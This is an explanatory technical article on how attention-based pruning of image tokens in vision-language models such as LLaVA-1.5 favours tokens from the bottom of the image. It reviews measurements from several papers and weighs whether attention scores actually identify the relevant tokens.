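# Positional bias in the attention scores used to prune image tokens

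## How attention decides which image tokens a model keeps

A vision-language model is a language model that takes in images as well as text. A vision encoder turns each image into hundreds or thousands of vectors, called image tokens, each representing a small patch of the image. The model processes these in the same sequence as the words. Image tokens usually far outnumber the words and account for much of the computation, so many speed-up methods discard most of them partway through. A common approach is to rank the image tokens by attention, the weights the model already computes to move information between tokens, and discard those that receive little attention from the text.

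Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Feather the Throttle*, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Text-Visual Attention*, found that this ranking favours tokens late in the sequence, usually those from the bottom of the image, whatever the image shows. Positional bias is the part of a token's score or rank that comes from its place in the sequence rather than its content. Explaining how it could arise requires knowing how a patch gets its place, how that place affects the attention score, and how pruning methods use the score.

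### From picture to sequence

LLaVA-1.5, an open model on which much of this research runs, has three parts. The vision encoder cuts an image of 336 by 336 pixels into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and produces one feature vector per patch. An adapter, which is a small neural network, maps each feature vector to the size that the language model expects. The language model then processes the resulting 576 image tokens together with the text. Endo and colleagues write this kind of pipeline as

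$$h_{\text{img}} = p(f(x_{\text{img}})), \qquad y = \text{LM}([h_{\text{img}}; h_{\text{prompt}}])$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $p$ the adapter, $y$ the output text, and the square brackets mean that the two lists of vectors stand end to end. Inside the encoder, every patch can exchange information with every other patch. An image token is therefore not a pure record of its own patch; it may carry something about the rest of the picture too.

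The model flattens the two-dimensional grid of patches into a one-dimensional sequence, usually in raster order, which goes row by row from the top left to the bottom right. Counting from zero, token $i$ lies in row $\lfloor i/24 \rfloor$. Horizontally adjacent patches are one position apart in the sequence, but vertically adjacent patches are 24 positions apart. The last patch of a row is also next to the first patch of the row below in the sequence, although they lie at opposite edges of the image.

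The full input also has a fixed order. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a system prompt (a general message that sets the model's behaviour), then the image tokens, then the user's instruction, then the answer as the model generates it. The bottom row of the image is therefore the row closest to the instruction.

The language model applies a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Image tokens cannot attend to a question that comes after them, so for a given system prompt, their vectors are the same whether the user asks about the dog or the sky. Only the text tokens can combine information from the image and the question, which is a decent reason to use them when deciding which parts of the image to keep. The mask also gives later image tokens access to more of the image. The bottom-right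 token can attend to the entire image, while the top-left token can attend only to itself and the system prompt. A late image token might therefore hold information about patches far above it.

### The attention score

A language model of this kind is a stack of layers (32 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5), and each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. In each head, every token has a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. The query of token $m$ and the key of token $n$ give a score, a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the head's output for token $m$ is the weighted sum of the values:

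$$s_{m,n} = \frac{q_m^\top k_n}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{m,n} = \frac{e^{s_{m,n}}}{\sum_{j \le m} e^{s_{m,j}}}, \qquad o_m = \sum_{n \le m} a_{m,n}\, v_n$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, the limit $j \le m$ is the causal mask, and $a_{m,n}$ is the attention that token $n$ receives from token $m$. Because of the exponential, the ratio between the attention that two image tokens receive from the same text token depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring token about 2.7 times as much attention, but even a tiny gap is enough to rank it above the other.

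Nothing in this score depends directly on where the tokens stand. Many language models, including the one inside LLaVA-1.5, add that dependence with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by angles set by its position before taking the dot product. The method splits a vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and turns pair $j$ of the token at position $m$ by the angle $m\theta_j$. Some pairs turn quickly from one position to the next and others very slowly. If $R_m$ stands for the whole set of rotations at position $m$, the dot product becomes

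$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k = \sum_j |q_j|\,|k_j| \cos\big((m-n)\theta_j + \phi_j\big)$$

where $q_j$ and $k_j$ are the $j$-th pairs and $\phi_j$ is the angle from $k_j$ to $q_j$ before any rotation. The absolute positions have dropped out. What remains is a function of the query, the key and the relative distance $m - n$.

Two patches with identical keys can therefore get different scores from the same text token because one is higher in the image. The formula alone does not determine which patch scores higher. Endo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues attribute the bias to distance decay, a claimed tendency of rotary scores to fall as distance grows. That claim needs further argument, because each cosine can rise or fall with distance depending on $\phi_j$.

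### FastV, step by step

Chen and colleagues introduced FastV, the method that most later work either builds on or criticises. They started from the observation that, after the second layer of LLaVA-1.5, an image token receives on average only 0.21 per cent of the attention that a system-prompt token does. If the later layers barely use the image tokens, much of the computation spent on them looks wasted.

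That observation concerns image tokens as a class. FastV also relies on the assumption that the image tokens receiving more attention are the ones worth keeping. This assumption could be false even if the observation is true, since all image tokens might matter little after layer 2, in which case almost any selection would work.

The method has two settings, the pruning layer $K$ and the pruning ratio $R$. In the form that later studies examine, it works as follows:

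1. Run the first $K$ layers on the full sequence.
2. In each attention head, read off the attention that every image token receives from the last text token.
3. Average these numbers over the heads, which gives one score per image token.
4. Sort the image tokens by score.
5. Discard the lowest $R$ per cent.
6. Run the remaining layers on the shorter sequence.

Endo and colleagues note that the surviving tokens keep their original position numbers, so a patch from the top of the picture does not move closer to the question when the patches between them are pruned.

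Papers define the score in step 2 differently. Chen and colleagues define it as the average attention a token receives from all other tokens, and their ECCV version uses the same wording. Endo and colleagues write that in practice the score is the attention from the last text token, and Zhang and colleagues describe FastV in the same way. Position can affect the two scores quite differently. Under the causal mask, queries early in the sequence divide their attention among few tokens, so each of those tokens gets a large share. If every query spread its attention evenly, an average over all queries would favour the top of the image, while last-token attention would be equal for every image token. The evidence of a bias towards the bottom comes from last-token attention, so "FastV's ranking score" here means last-token attention.

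Because step 3 averages attention over heads, a single head can give a token a high rank. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 32 heads per layer. With more than 600 tokens in the sequence, an even spread would give each token less than 0.002 of the attention. A head that puts 0.32 of its attention on one image token adds 0.01 to that token's average, which is enough to rank it above hundreds of others even if the other 31 heads ignore it.

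FastV ranks an image's tokens against each other by attention score and keeps the same number even when the scores are close together. It keeps as many tokens from a photograph of a blank wall as from a page of small print.

The choice of $K$ depends mostly on how much computation it saves, since pruning saves nothing in the layers before it. Endo and colleagues calculate that pruning with $K = 3$ and $R = 75$ per cent saves 68 per cent of the arithmetic operations that the language model performs on image tokens. The same cut after layer 16 of 32 would save only about 38 per cent, according to Chen and colleagues' formula for the operations in one layer. Designers who want speed therefore have a strong reason to prune early, when the last text token has had just two or three layers to take up information from the question.

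*PyramidDrop* (Xing, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the model's 32 layers into four equal stages and drops half of the remaining image tokens at the end of each of the first three. LLaVA-1.5 therefore processes 576 image tokens in the first eight layers, 288 in the next eight, then 144, then 72. PyramidDrop ranks the image tokens by the dot product between the last instruction token's query and each image token's key. This signal is close to FastV's, but PyramidDrop computes it in later layers and does so three times.

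*SparseVLM* selects the text tokens that are relevant to the picture (in "what colour is the umbrella?", presumably "umbrella" more than "is") and scores the image tokens using only the attention from those. It does not rely on the last text token, which is often part of the fixed template that marks where the answer begins. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting score as the average attention from the selected words. Like PyramidDrop, SparseVLM prunes progressively over several layers, and it needs no extra training.

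### A worked example

Suppose that 40 text tokens follow the 576 image tokens of LLaVA-1.5. Numbering from the first image token, the image occupies positions 0 to 575 and the text occupies positions 576 to 615. (The system prompt comes earlier and shifts all these positions by the same amount, so it has no effect on the distances.) The distances from the last text token are then:

| Patch | Token | Row | Distance from the last text token |
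|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 0 | 615 |
| Top right | 23 | 0 | 592 |
| Near the centre | 300 | 12 | 315 |
| Bottom left | 552 | 23 | 63 |
| Bottom right | 575 | 23 | 40 |

Moving across the width of the picture changes the distance by 23, while moving from the top row to the bottom row changes it by 552. An effect of distance on the score will therefore appear almost entirely as an effect of height in the picture. A shorter question does not help much. With 10 text tokens instead of 40, the distances to the two extreme corners are 585 and 10, and the gap between them is still 575.

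When FastV prunes 75 per cent of 576 image tokens, it keeps 144, the equivalent of six rows. If it ranked tokens by position alone, with later tokens first, it would keep rows 18 to 23, the bottom quarter of the picture. Suppose the question is about a kite that fills a block of 48 patches in rows 2 to 7. The position-only ranking would keep none of those patches, while a random choice of 144 tokens would keep 12 of them on average. A ranking that put the kite first would keep all 48, along with 96 other tokens. Real rankings may not match any of these cases, and only measurement can show how strongly the kept tokens cluster at the bottom.

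### What "relevant" can mean

The pruning literature uses "relevant", and near-synonyms such as "important", for several different properties of a token. Zhao and colleagues summarize the usual assumption that image tokens with higher attention align better in meaning with the text, and that a method can drop the others with little loss of performance. This assumption conflates three properties that require different tests: what a token depicts, how removing it affects performance, and how much attention it receives.

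One test is whether the token lies on the object the question is about. This is easy to check on localisation tasks such as RefCOCO, where each example pairs a description with a box around the object it describes, by counting how many of the kept tokens fall inside the box. But many questions have no such object. The answer to "Was this photograph taken indoors?" might depend on the light, the floor or a window frame. And since the vision encoder mixes information between patches, a token outside the box can carry information about what is inside it.

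Another test is to remove a token and check whether the answer changes. This comes closest to the ordinary sense of relevance, which is how much the answer depends on the token's content, but the result depends on which other tokens are removed. If a red bus covers 100 patches, removing one will probably not change the answer to "what colour is the bus?", while removing all 100 probably will. The result also depends on when the token is removed, because a token removed after layer 3 may already have passed information to later tokens. Endo and colleagues separate this case from one in which the discarded tokens never reach the language model by recording which tokens the pruning method keeps and then running the model again with only those tokens. In either case, an unchanged answer is still ambiguous, since the model may have guessed it from the wording of the question or from the remaining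 image tokens.

The remaining test is whether the text attends to the token. It takes by far the least computation, because an ordinary run already produces the weights, and it is the only one of the three that is practical for a pruning method to apply to every new picture. But a large weight does not guarantee a large influence. The output in the formula above is a sum of weights times *values*, so a token with a high weight and an uninformative value vector may contribute nothing useful. Language models are known to have attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention despite having little meaning. Zhao and colleagues report that padding tokens, which come from the blank border added to make an image square, behave this way.

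Conversely, a token that receives little last-token attention at layer 3 may receive plenty from another word of the question or become important at layer 15. Once the method discards it, no later layer can use it.

Authors often support the same ranking with more than one of these tests. Xing and colleagues, for instance, show pictures in which the kept tokens gather around the object in the question, which is evidence about location, and report benchmark scores after pruning, which is evidence about removal. The ranking itself contains only attention weights, and it is an open question whether a high weight shows that a token lies on the object the user asked about, or that the answer would change without it.

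## How strongly the kept tokens cluster at the bottom of the image

Endo and colleagues measured the clustering in their model, which joins SigLIP, a vision encoder, to the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. They pruned 75 per cent of the image tokens after layer 3, using FastV's ranking by last-token attention. Across 12 benchmarks, which range from localisation to counting and questions about science diagrams, the average kept token lay 80.7 per cent of the way down the image. A method with no vertical preference would average 50 per cent, and one that kept only the bottom quarter would average 87.5. FastV's ranking was therefore about four-fifths of the way from no vertical preference to keeping only the bottom quarter.

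More than one pattern could produce an average position of 80.7. FastV might have taken 86 per cent of its tokens from the bottom quarter of the image and the rest evenly from the area above. Or it might have kept roughly two in three of the tokens in the bottom 39 per cent and none higher up. Whatever the pattern, if a quarter of all tokens are kept, an average of 80.7 means that at most about 22 per cent of the kept tokens came from the upper half.

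Endo and colleagues also ran a chi-square test, which rejected the hypothesis that the kept tokens are spread evenly over the rows (p < 0.05). The size of the effect is better evidence. The test adds little because with so many tokens it would detect even a slight unevenness, and because neighbouring tokens from one picture are not independent observations.

The same bias appears in LLaVA-1.5. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,000 image-text pairs from its instruction-tuning data through the 7-billion-parameter model and pruned 75 per cent of the image tokens after layer 2. FastV's ranking kept tokens more often at later positions in the sequence, and tokens at those positions also received more attention on average. The researchers then checked which parts of the sequence supplied the quarter of image tokens with the most attention. An unbiased ranking would draw about 25 per cent of these from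 each quarter of the sequence, but in the early layers the last quarter supplied a clearly larger share.

Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, repeated the count for FastV on 8,910 samples from POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Tokens near the end again received much more attention, and FastV kept them far more often. They do not name the model with this count, but their main FastV results are for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

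### One slope for attention, another for selection

Zhao and colleagues turned the tilt into a number that allows comparison between methods. They fitted an exponential curve

$$f(x) = \mu e^{\sigma x}, \qquad 0 \le x \le 1$$

where $x$ is a token's place in the image sequence as a fraction of its length, $\mu$ is the height of the curve at the start, and $\sigma$ is its steepness. The ratio between the two ends is $f(1)/f(0) = e^{\sigma}$, so $\mu$ drops out of the comparison. A flat curve has $\sigma = 0$, and a negative $\sigma$ would mean a preference for the top of the image.

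They fitted this curve twice for each method and benchmark, once to the average attention that each position receives and once to how often the method keeps the token there. For FastV on VQAv2, a benchmark of open questions about photographs, the attention curve has $\sigma = 0.91$. Since $e^{0.91} \approx 2.5$, the last image token gets about 2.5 times as much attention on average as the first. The selection curve has $\sigma = 2.56$, and $e^{2.56} \approx 13$, so FastV keeps the last token about 13 times as often as the first.

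The table lists the attention slope, then the selection slope, for four unmodified methods. HiMAP ranks image tokens by text-to-image attention in shallow layers and by attention among image tokens in deep layers. ScienceQA contains multiple-choice science questions, and MME contains yes-or-no questions that test a range of visual skills.

| Benchmark | FastV | PyramidDrop | SparseVLM | HiMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
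| VQAv2 | 0.91 / 2.56 | 1.29 / 2.48 | 1.37 / 2.00 | 0.99 / 2.90 |
| ScienceQA | 0.70 / 1.55 | 1.25 / 1.60 | 1.44 / 1.42 | 0.80 / 2.00 |
| POPE | 0.96 / 2.73 | 1.45 / 2.51 | 1.52 / 2.07 | 1.00 / 3.06 |
| MME | 0.80 / 2.07 | 1.07 / 2.06 | 1.12 / 1.66 | 0.94 / 2.39 |

Every value is positive. The bias toward the bottom of the image remains even when a method uses selected words of the question to score image tokens, as SparseVLM does, or prunes in several steps. At the extremes, SparseVLM on ScienceQA keeps the last token about 4 times as often as the first, and HiMAP on POPE keeps it about 21 times as often.

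These slopes can be converted to the scale that Endo and colleagues used. If the fitted curve described the selection exactly, the average kept token would lie at

$$\bar{x} = \frac{e^{\sigma}}{e^{\sigma}-1} - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

of the way along the sequence. For FastV on VQAv2 this comes to 69 per cent, with about half of the kept tokens in the last quarter of the sequence and under 8 per cent in the first. Over the whole table the average runs from 61 to 72 per cent. That is a strong tilt, but noticeably weaker than 80.7. Matching Endo and colleagues' figure would take a $\sigma$ of about 5.

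Some gap is unsurprising, because the two groups used different models and benchmarks, and an exponential only roughly summarises a noisy curve. Padding may explain part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues sorted the images in TextVQA (questions about writing in pictures) by shape and found that FastV tended to keep tokens from the lower regions of square images, but often kept tokens from the blank border in portrait and landscape images. LLaVA-1.5 puts this border above and below the scene in a landscape image, so tokens kept from the upper strip raise the average position, even though they are no more useful than those from the lower strip.

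The selection slope seems to vary more with the kind of picture than with the kind of question. VQAv2 and POPE ask quite different questions, but both draw their photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and their slopes are close for each of the four methods (2.56 and 2.73 for FastV, 2.00 and 2.07 for SparseVLM). ScienceQA, whose pictures are illustrations for science questions, has the lowest slope for every method. $\sigma$ is therefore not a pure measure of positional bias, since a bias that came from position alone should not depend on the source of the pictures.

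### Why a cut steepens the slope

The selection slope is steeper than the attention slope in 15 of the 16 pairs in the table, because pruning turns a graded score into a decision to keep or drop each token. Pruning fully keeps a token that scores just above the cutoff and removes one that scores just below it, so the selection slope depends on how often the tokens at each position score above the cutoff.

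In an invented example with roughly FastV's numbers, the typical attention score rises smoothly from 1 at the first image token to 2.5 at the last. Individual scores vary around the typical score for their position because pictures and questions differ. About two-thirds fall within a factor of 1.65 of it (the logarithm of the score follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5). Keeping about a quarter of all tokens then requires a cutoff score of about 2.3.

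Pruning keeps a token in the first position only if it gets 2.3 times the usual attention for that position, and only 4 or 5 per cent of tokens there do. A token in the last position needs slightly less than its usual attention to be kept, and about 55 per cent get enough. A 2.5-fold difference in attention therefore becomes a roughly 12-fold difference in selection, close to what Zhao and colleagues measured for FastV on VQAv2.

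How much the cut amplifies the slope depends on the scatter in the scores. With no scatter, even the slightest slope would make the method keep exactly the bottom quarter every time. With very wide scatter (two-thirds of scores within a factor of 7.4 of the typical one), the same attention slope would make the method keep about 18 per cent of tokens in the first position and 33 per cent in the last. This ratio of 1.8 is smaller than the ratio in attention.

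Amplification is common, but the table has one exception, SparseVLM on ScienceQA, where the slope falls from 1.44 for attention to 1.42 for selection. On all four benchmarks, SparseVLM has a steeper attention slope than FastV but a gentler selection slope. Wider scatter in its scores would produce that pattern, but SparseVLM also prunes in several rounds and recycles some discarded tokens, either of which could flatten the selection. The attention slope alone is a poor guide to which tokens a method keeps, because average attention can tilt only mildly toward the bottom of the image while the kept tokens cluster there strongly.

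### Whether the pictures themselves could explain it

Kept tokens might cluster at the bottom because the things people ask about are there. Photographs have more sky at the top and more tables, dogs and shoes lower down. If that fully explained the clustering, the ranking would be working as intended, and the measurements so far would show no positional bias in the sense used here.

*Multi-Cue Adaptive Visual Token Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) averages the attention on each image token in LLaVA-1.5-7B over 1,000 random samples from VQAv2, and again over 1,000 from MMBench, a multiple-choice test of perception and reasoning. Within any one layer, the two averages are almost identical. This is some evidence of a fixed preference for certain positions, but two large sets of ordinary pictures could also share a typical layout, and averaging removes whatever is particular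 to each image.

A second comparison is with attention in the vision encoder, which in LLaVA-1.5 is CLIP. CLIP adds a summary token (written [CLS]) that attends to every patch. Zhang and colleagues found that this token's attention, in the layer from which LLaVA-1.5 takes its image features, falls mainly on patches near the centre. *Global Compression Commander* (2025), a study of LLaVA-NeXT, reports that attention in CLIP's last layer falls on the upper regions of the image. The two findings differ, but in neither is attention concentrated at the bottom. The encoder's attention doesn't prove where the important content is, and it is computed without the question. Still, if the important content in most pictures were at the lower edge, it would be odd for the encoder's attention to fall so consistently elsewhere.

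Turning every image upside down would better distinguish the two explanations. The kept tokens would move to the top with the shoes and tables if the ranking followed content, but stay at the bottom if it followed position. Even without that test, the comparisons between tasks and with the encoder make it unlikely that content alone explains the tilt, though it may well account for some of it, as the lower slopes on ScienceQA suggest.

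### How the tilt changes with depth

The bias toward the bottom of the image is strongest in the early layers, where pruning saves the most computation. Endo and colleagues repeated their analysis with pruning after layers 8, 16 and 24, and the bias shrank as pruning moved later. Zhang and colleagues found the bias in LLaVA-1.5-7B from the first layer onward. It was more pronounced in the shallow layers and weaker after the tenth.

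The bias does not vanish, however. Zhang and colleagues plotted all 32 layers in their appendix and described a general trend of attention rising towards later image tokens. *Multi-Cue Adaptive Visual Token Pruning* finds that the pattern changes only slightly from layer to layer, and that some of the same tokens receive the most attention throughout. These observations are compatible with the fading that Endo and colleagues saw, because the overall rise towards later tokens could weaken while a few fixed positions keep attracting attention. But they mean that pruning at a late layer does not necessarily avoid positional effects.

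The appendix plots are also relevant to the two definitions of FastV's score. Zhang and colleagues separately plot the attention that image tokens receive from the last token, the instruction tokens, other image tokens and all tokens together. Attention rises towards later positions in all four cases, so the clustering does not seem to depend on using the last text token to score image tokens. The rise is somewhat surprising for the average over all queries, because the causal mask alone would favour early tokens.

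PyramidDrop's values in the table fit less well with fading. The method as published prunes after layers 8, 16 and 24, where the tilt should be weaker, yet its attention slopes are steeper than FastV's on every benchmark. Zhao and colleagues do not say which layer these values come from, and in some of their other experiments they apply PyramidDrop's pruning at layer 2. Without knowing the layer, we cannot use the comparison as evidence for or against fading.

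The depth at which the positional bias fades may depend on the model or the ranking rule. *EffiVLM-BENCH* (2025) examines LLaVA-OV-7B with VL-Cache, a method that decides at each layer which tokens' stored keys and values to keep. With only 5 per cent kept, across six benchmarks, the selected image tokens cluster near the end of the sequence in the first two layers but are spread much more evenly by the third. In Endo and colleagues' model, by contrast, the bias was still severe after layer 3.

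*VScan* (2025) adds up the attention that the last instruction token gives to all image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and finds that most of the interaction between text and image happens in the middle layers. A method that prunes after layer 2 or 3 therefore ranks the tokens when position strongly affects the ranking and the model has barely started to use the image to answer the question.

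### Other models, tiled images and video

Almost all of these numbers come from LLaVA-1.5 or models built much like it. *D2Pruner* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, December 2025) tested a wider range of models. It ran more than 1,000 random COCO images through several models with the same general request to describe the picture, then averaged the attention that each image position received from the last text token. Averaging over many images with a fixed prompt leaves mostly each model's positional bias. LLaVA gave more attention to the bottom of the image, as others had found, while InternVL and QwenVL, two more recent families of open models, gave more attention to all the edges.

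Attention rankings therefore favor the bottom of the image only in some models. The preference for the edges is also hard to explain by image content, since people tend to point the camera at their subject, which puts it near the middle.

Neither of the measures used above would detect a preference for the edges of the image. If a method kept only tokens from the border, in equal numbers on every side, its average kept token would lie 50 per cent of the way down, the same as for a method with no preference. The exponential curve can only rise or fall along the sequence, so a pattern that is high at both ends would give a $\sigma$ near zero. A low score on either measure therefore rules out only a vertical tilt. Finding other shapes of bias requires the full map of positions. For InternVL and QwenVL, Zhang, Yu and colleagues give the shape of the pattern but no figure for its strength.

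When an image is tiled, a token late in the sequence may not be low in the picture. LLaVA-NeXT scales a large picture to fit a grid, cuts it into square crops, and feeds the language model the crops along with a small thumbnail of the whole picture. A two-by-two grid gives five images of 576 tokens each, or 2,880 in total, and every part of the scene appears twice, once coarsely and once in detail. If a model lines up its crops one after another, the top row of the last crop comes after the bottom row of the first. A preference for late tokens would then favour one corner of the scene, and a measurement by place in the sequence, like the one in *EffiVLM-BENCH*, does not directly measure height in the image.

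The most extreme figure comes from video, where the sequence also runs through time. *AdaTP* (2025) studies clips of 32 frames, each divided into a grid of 14 by 14 patches. At layer 1, the last four frames contain 86.8 per cent of the tokens whose attention scores are in the top tenth, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected from an even spread. A method that kept only that top tenth would keep about 1.5 per cent of the tokens in the other 28 frames, leaving the model very few tokens for answering a question about the middle of the clip.

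In video, too, the bias is more than a preference for late tokens. When *AdaTP* sums the attention over whole frames, the first and last few frames receive a lot and the middle of the clip receives the least. The same few grid positions receive heavy attention in every frame, even when both the video and the question change.

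## The view that attention marks the relevant image tokens

An attention ranking can favour the bottom of the image and still carry information about content. If position raises the scores of all tokens in the same image row equally, the tokens on a dog can still outrank those on the grass beside it. Pruning by attention only requires that the image tokens the text attends to most are generally the ones the answer depends on.

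There is a decent mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose a text token gives an image token the weight $a$, and we delete that image token. The softmax shares its weight among the remaining tokens, and the head's output changes from $o$ to $o'$:

$$o' - o = \frac{a}{1-a}\,(o - v)$$

Here $v$ is the value vector of the deleted token. If $a$ is 0.001, the output moves by only about a thousandth of the distance between $o$ and $v$. Low attention therefore guarantees a small change relative to that distance, although high attention doesn't guarantee that a token matters. The guarantee holds only for that head, layer and text token. FastV uses the attention at one layer to delete tokens from all later layers, so it also depends on the ranking staying roughly valid in those layers.

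### FastV's evidence from 2024

In 2024, Chen and colleagues claimed that a model could drop half of its image tokens after layer 2 with almost no loss of performance. They ran 1,000 image-text pairs through LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured how each generated token distributed its attention. After the second layer, an average of 85 per cent went to the system prompt, which leaves at most 15 per cent for the image, the question and the answer so far. In a head with exactly that split, the less-attended half of the image tokens would receive at most 7.5 per cent of the attention. By the formula above, deleting them would move the head's output by at most 8 per cent of the distance between that output and the deleted tokens' weighted average value vector.

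Chen and colleagues suggested that the first layers gather the image information needed for the instruction into a few "anchor" tokens outside the image, and that the later layers mostly read from those tokens. They tested the pruning on two captioning benchmarks (Nocaps and Flickr30k) and two question-answering benchmarks (A-OKVQA and MMMU). The table gives the average score over all four, with pruning after layer 2.

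| Model | All tokens | 50% pruned | 75% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69.8 | 69.7 | 67.1 | 55.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 73.6 | 73.6 | 73.0 | 65.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat-7B | 69.7 | 69.2 | 67.0 | 61.7 |

Pruning half of the tokens lowers scores by half a point at most. Pruning 90 per cent lowers them much more, and in LLaVA-1.5-7B the losses are mainly in captioning. The model's Nocaps score drops from 99.8 to 72.1, while its accuracy on A-OKVQA drops only from 76.7 to 70.1. That makes some sense, since a caption may describe any part of the image.

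These results show that the model can do without many of its image tokens after layer 2. Testing whether attention picks the right ones to keep requires a comparison with another selection of the same size. Chen and colleagues made this comparison on a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B that they had retrained. Dropping the lowest-ranked half of the tokens lowered the average score on the four benchmarks by 0.1 points, while dropping a random half lowered it by 0.8. The attention ranking did better on every benchmark, with the largest gap on Flickr30k (70.0 against 68.3), but the gap on A-OKVQA was only 0.2 points, and they report no error margins. Attention seems to have helped a little, but most of the reduction in computation would have been possible without it.

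The system prompt draws the most attention although it contains almost no information about the task. When Chen and colleagues deleted the first half of it, the Nocaps score fell from 100.3 to 17.5, and on A-OKVQA and MMMU the model stopped giving valid answers. Removing these tokens therefore showed that the model depended heavily on them, as their high attention suggested. But it can hardly have depended on their content, since the prompt is the same general message every time. An image token could in principle also rank high for a reason unrelated to its content.

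### Keeping the lowest-ranked tokens instead

Wen and colleagues reversed FastV's ranking, keeping the image tokens with the least attention. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on eight benchmarks. With 144 of the 576 tokens left, the usual ranking preserved 89.8 per cent of full performance and the reversed ranking 70.8 per cent. With 64 tokens left, the figures were 78.2 and 61.8 per cent.

The gap between keeping the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked tokens varies a lot between benchmarks. On MMBench, the model scored 59.3 with the highest-ranked 144 tokens, 36.9 with the lowest-ranked 144, and 64.7 without pruning. On TextVQA, it scored 53.6 with the highest-ranked and 36.9 with the lowest-ranked. On VizWiz, which uses people's own, often poor, photographs, the scores were 51.3 and 48.4, compared with 50.0 without pruning.

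If last-token attention were pure noise, the two selections should have done about equally well. They clearly did not, so the ranking carries some information that matters by the removal test. (A random choice of 144 tokens beat both, at 95.0 per cent, which is a problem for the view even so.)

However, the information could be about position. FastV's usual ranking keeps mostly tokens from the bottom of the image, so the reversed ranking keeps mostly tokens from the top. In the previous section's invented example, pruning kept the last token about 12 times as often as the first. Keeping the lowest-scoring quarter instead would reverse that ratio. Wen and colleagues were therefore comparing two parts of the image as well as two levels of attention. The lower part might be more useful for reasons unrelated to what the text attends to, such as the usual layout of photographs or the extra context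 that the causal mask gives to later tokens.

Ranking the tokens by row number alone and then reversing that ranking might reproduce some of the 19-point gap, but how much is unknown without running the experiment. A cleaner test would reverse the attention ranking separately within each row, so that both selections contained the same number of tokens from each row. Any remaining gap could not come from a preference for the bottom of the image.

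### Finding one image among several

If attention from the text marks what the question is about, it should help most when the question determines which part of the input matters. Wen and colleagues tested this on Visual Haystack, a benchmark that gives the model several images. The model has to find the image that matches a phrase, then judge whether it contains a certain object. For example, it might have to say whether the image with the truck also contains a dog.

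They compared FastV with a text-free variant that ranks image tokens by the attention they receive from the last *image* token. In LLaVA's usual input order that token comes before the question, so its attention cannot depend on what the user asks. Both methods pruned 77.8 per cent of the image tokens. With three images to choose from, the results were:

| Selection | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No pruning | 66.18 ± 1.58 |
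| FastV | 58.34 ± 1.61 |
| FastV without text | 55.82 ± 1.49 |
| Random | 55.59 ± 1.49 |

This is a yes-or-no task, so guessing would score about 50 if the answers are balanced. On that assumption, FastV kept about half of the unpruned model's advantage over guessing, while the text-free variant kept about a third and did no better than choosing tokens at random.

FastV and its text-free variant differ in the direction the view predicts, and Wen and colleagues conclude that guidance from the text matters for tasks of this kind. But the difference is 2.5 points, and each score has a margin of about 1.5. If those margins are standard errors, a difference of this size would occur fairly often by chance. With ten images, the test can show almost nothing, since even the unpruned model scores only 53.47.

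This design separates content from position better than the reversed ranking does, because neither method deliberately prefers the opposite end of the sequence. It doesn't separate them completely, because switching between the last image token and the last text token also changes every distance. The last image token is right next to the other tokens of the last image, while the last text token is further away.

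SparseVLM provides a second hint. When Wen and colleagues gave the model only the correct image, it scored 86.46 without pruning, 81.26 with SparseVLM and 76.30 with FastV. SparseVLM may have done better than FastV because it uses only selected words to score the image tokens, but it also prunes in several rounds, which could explain the difference just as well.

### Rankings from deeper layers

The best evidence for the view comes from the model's later layers. When Endo and colleagues removed 75 per cent of the image tokens after layers 8, 16 and 24 instead of layer 3, the bias towards the bottom of the image faded and, in the example they show, the kept tokens were concentrated around the object in the description. Accuracy also improved. On localisation tasks, the average score was 5.9 when they pruned after layer 3 and 23.3 after layer 8. The percentage losses they report imply that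 the unpruned model scores about 53. Pruning from layer 16 onwards reduced scores only slightly, even on these tasks.

The ranking may have become good by layer 16, but the model has also had 16 layers in which to use all of its image tokens. If the text tokens have taken up what they need by then, even a poor selection would do little damage. Chen and colleagues had seen something similar on OCR-VQA, a benchmark of questions about text in images. When they pruned at a deep layer, the number of tokens they removed made hardly any difference, and they took this as a sign that image tokens are largely redundant in deep layers.

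Endo and colleagues ran an experiment that separates these explanations, at least for the earlier layers. They gave the model only the tokens that the ranking selected at layer 3, or only those it selected at layer 8, from the start, so neither selection could benefit from extra layers with the full image. They ranked the tokens by a modified score, last-token attention computed without the rotary position encoding, so the results concern that score and not FastV's own.

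| Benchmark | Score with tokens chosen at layer 3 | Score with tokens chosen at layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 16.3 | 29.8 |
| RefCOCO+ | 14.5 | 26.8 |
| RefCOCOg | 16.2 | 29.8 |
| OCID-Ref | 23.8 | 26.7 |

On the three RefCOCO benchmarks, the tokens from layer 8 gave scores more than 80 per cent higher than the tokens from layer 3. On OCID-Ref, a dataset of cluttered scenes for robots, the gain was only 12 per cent.

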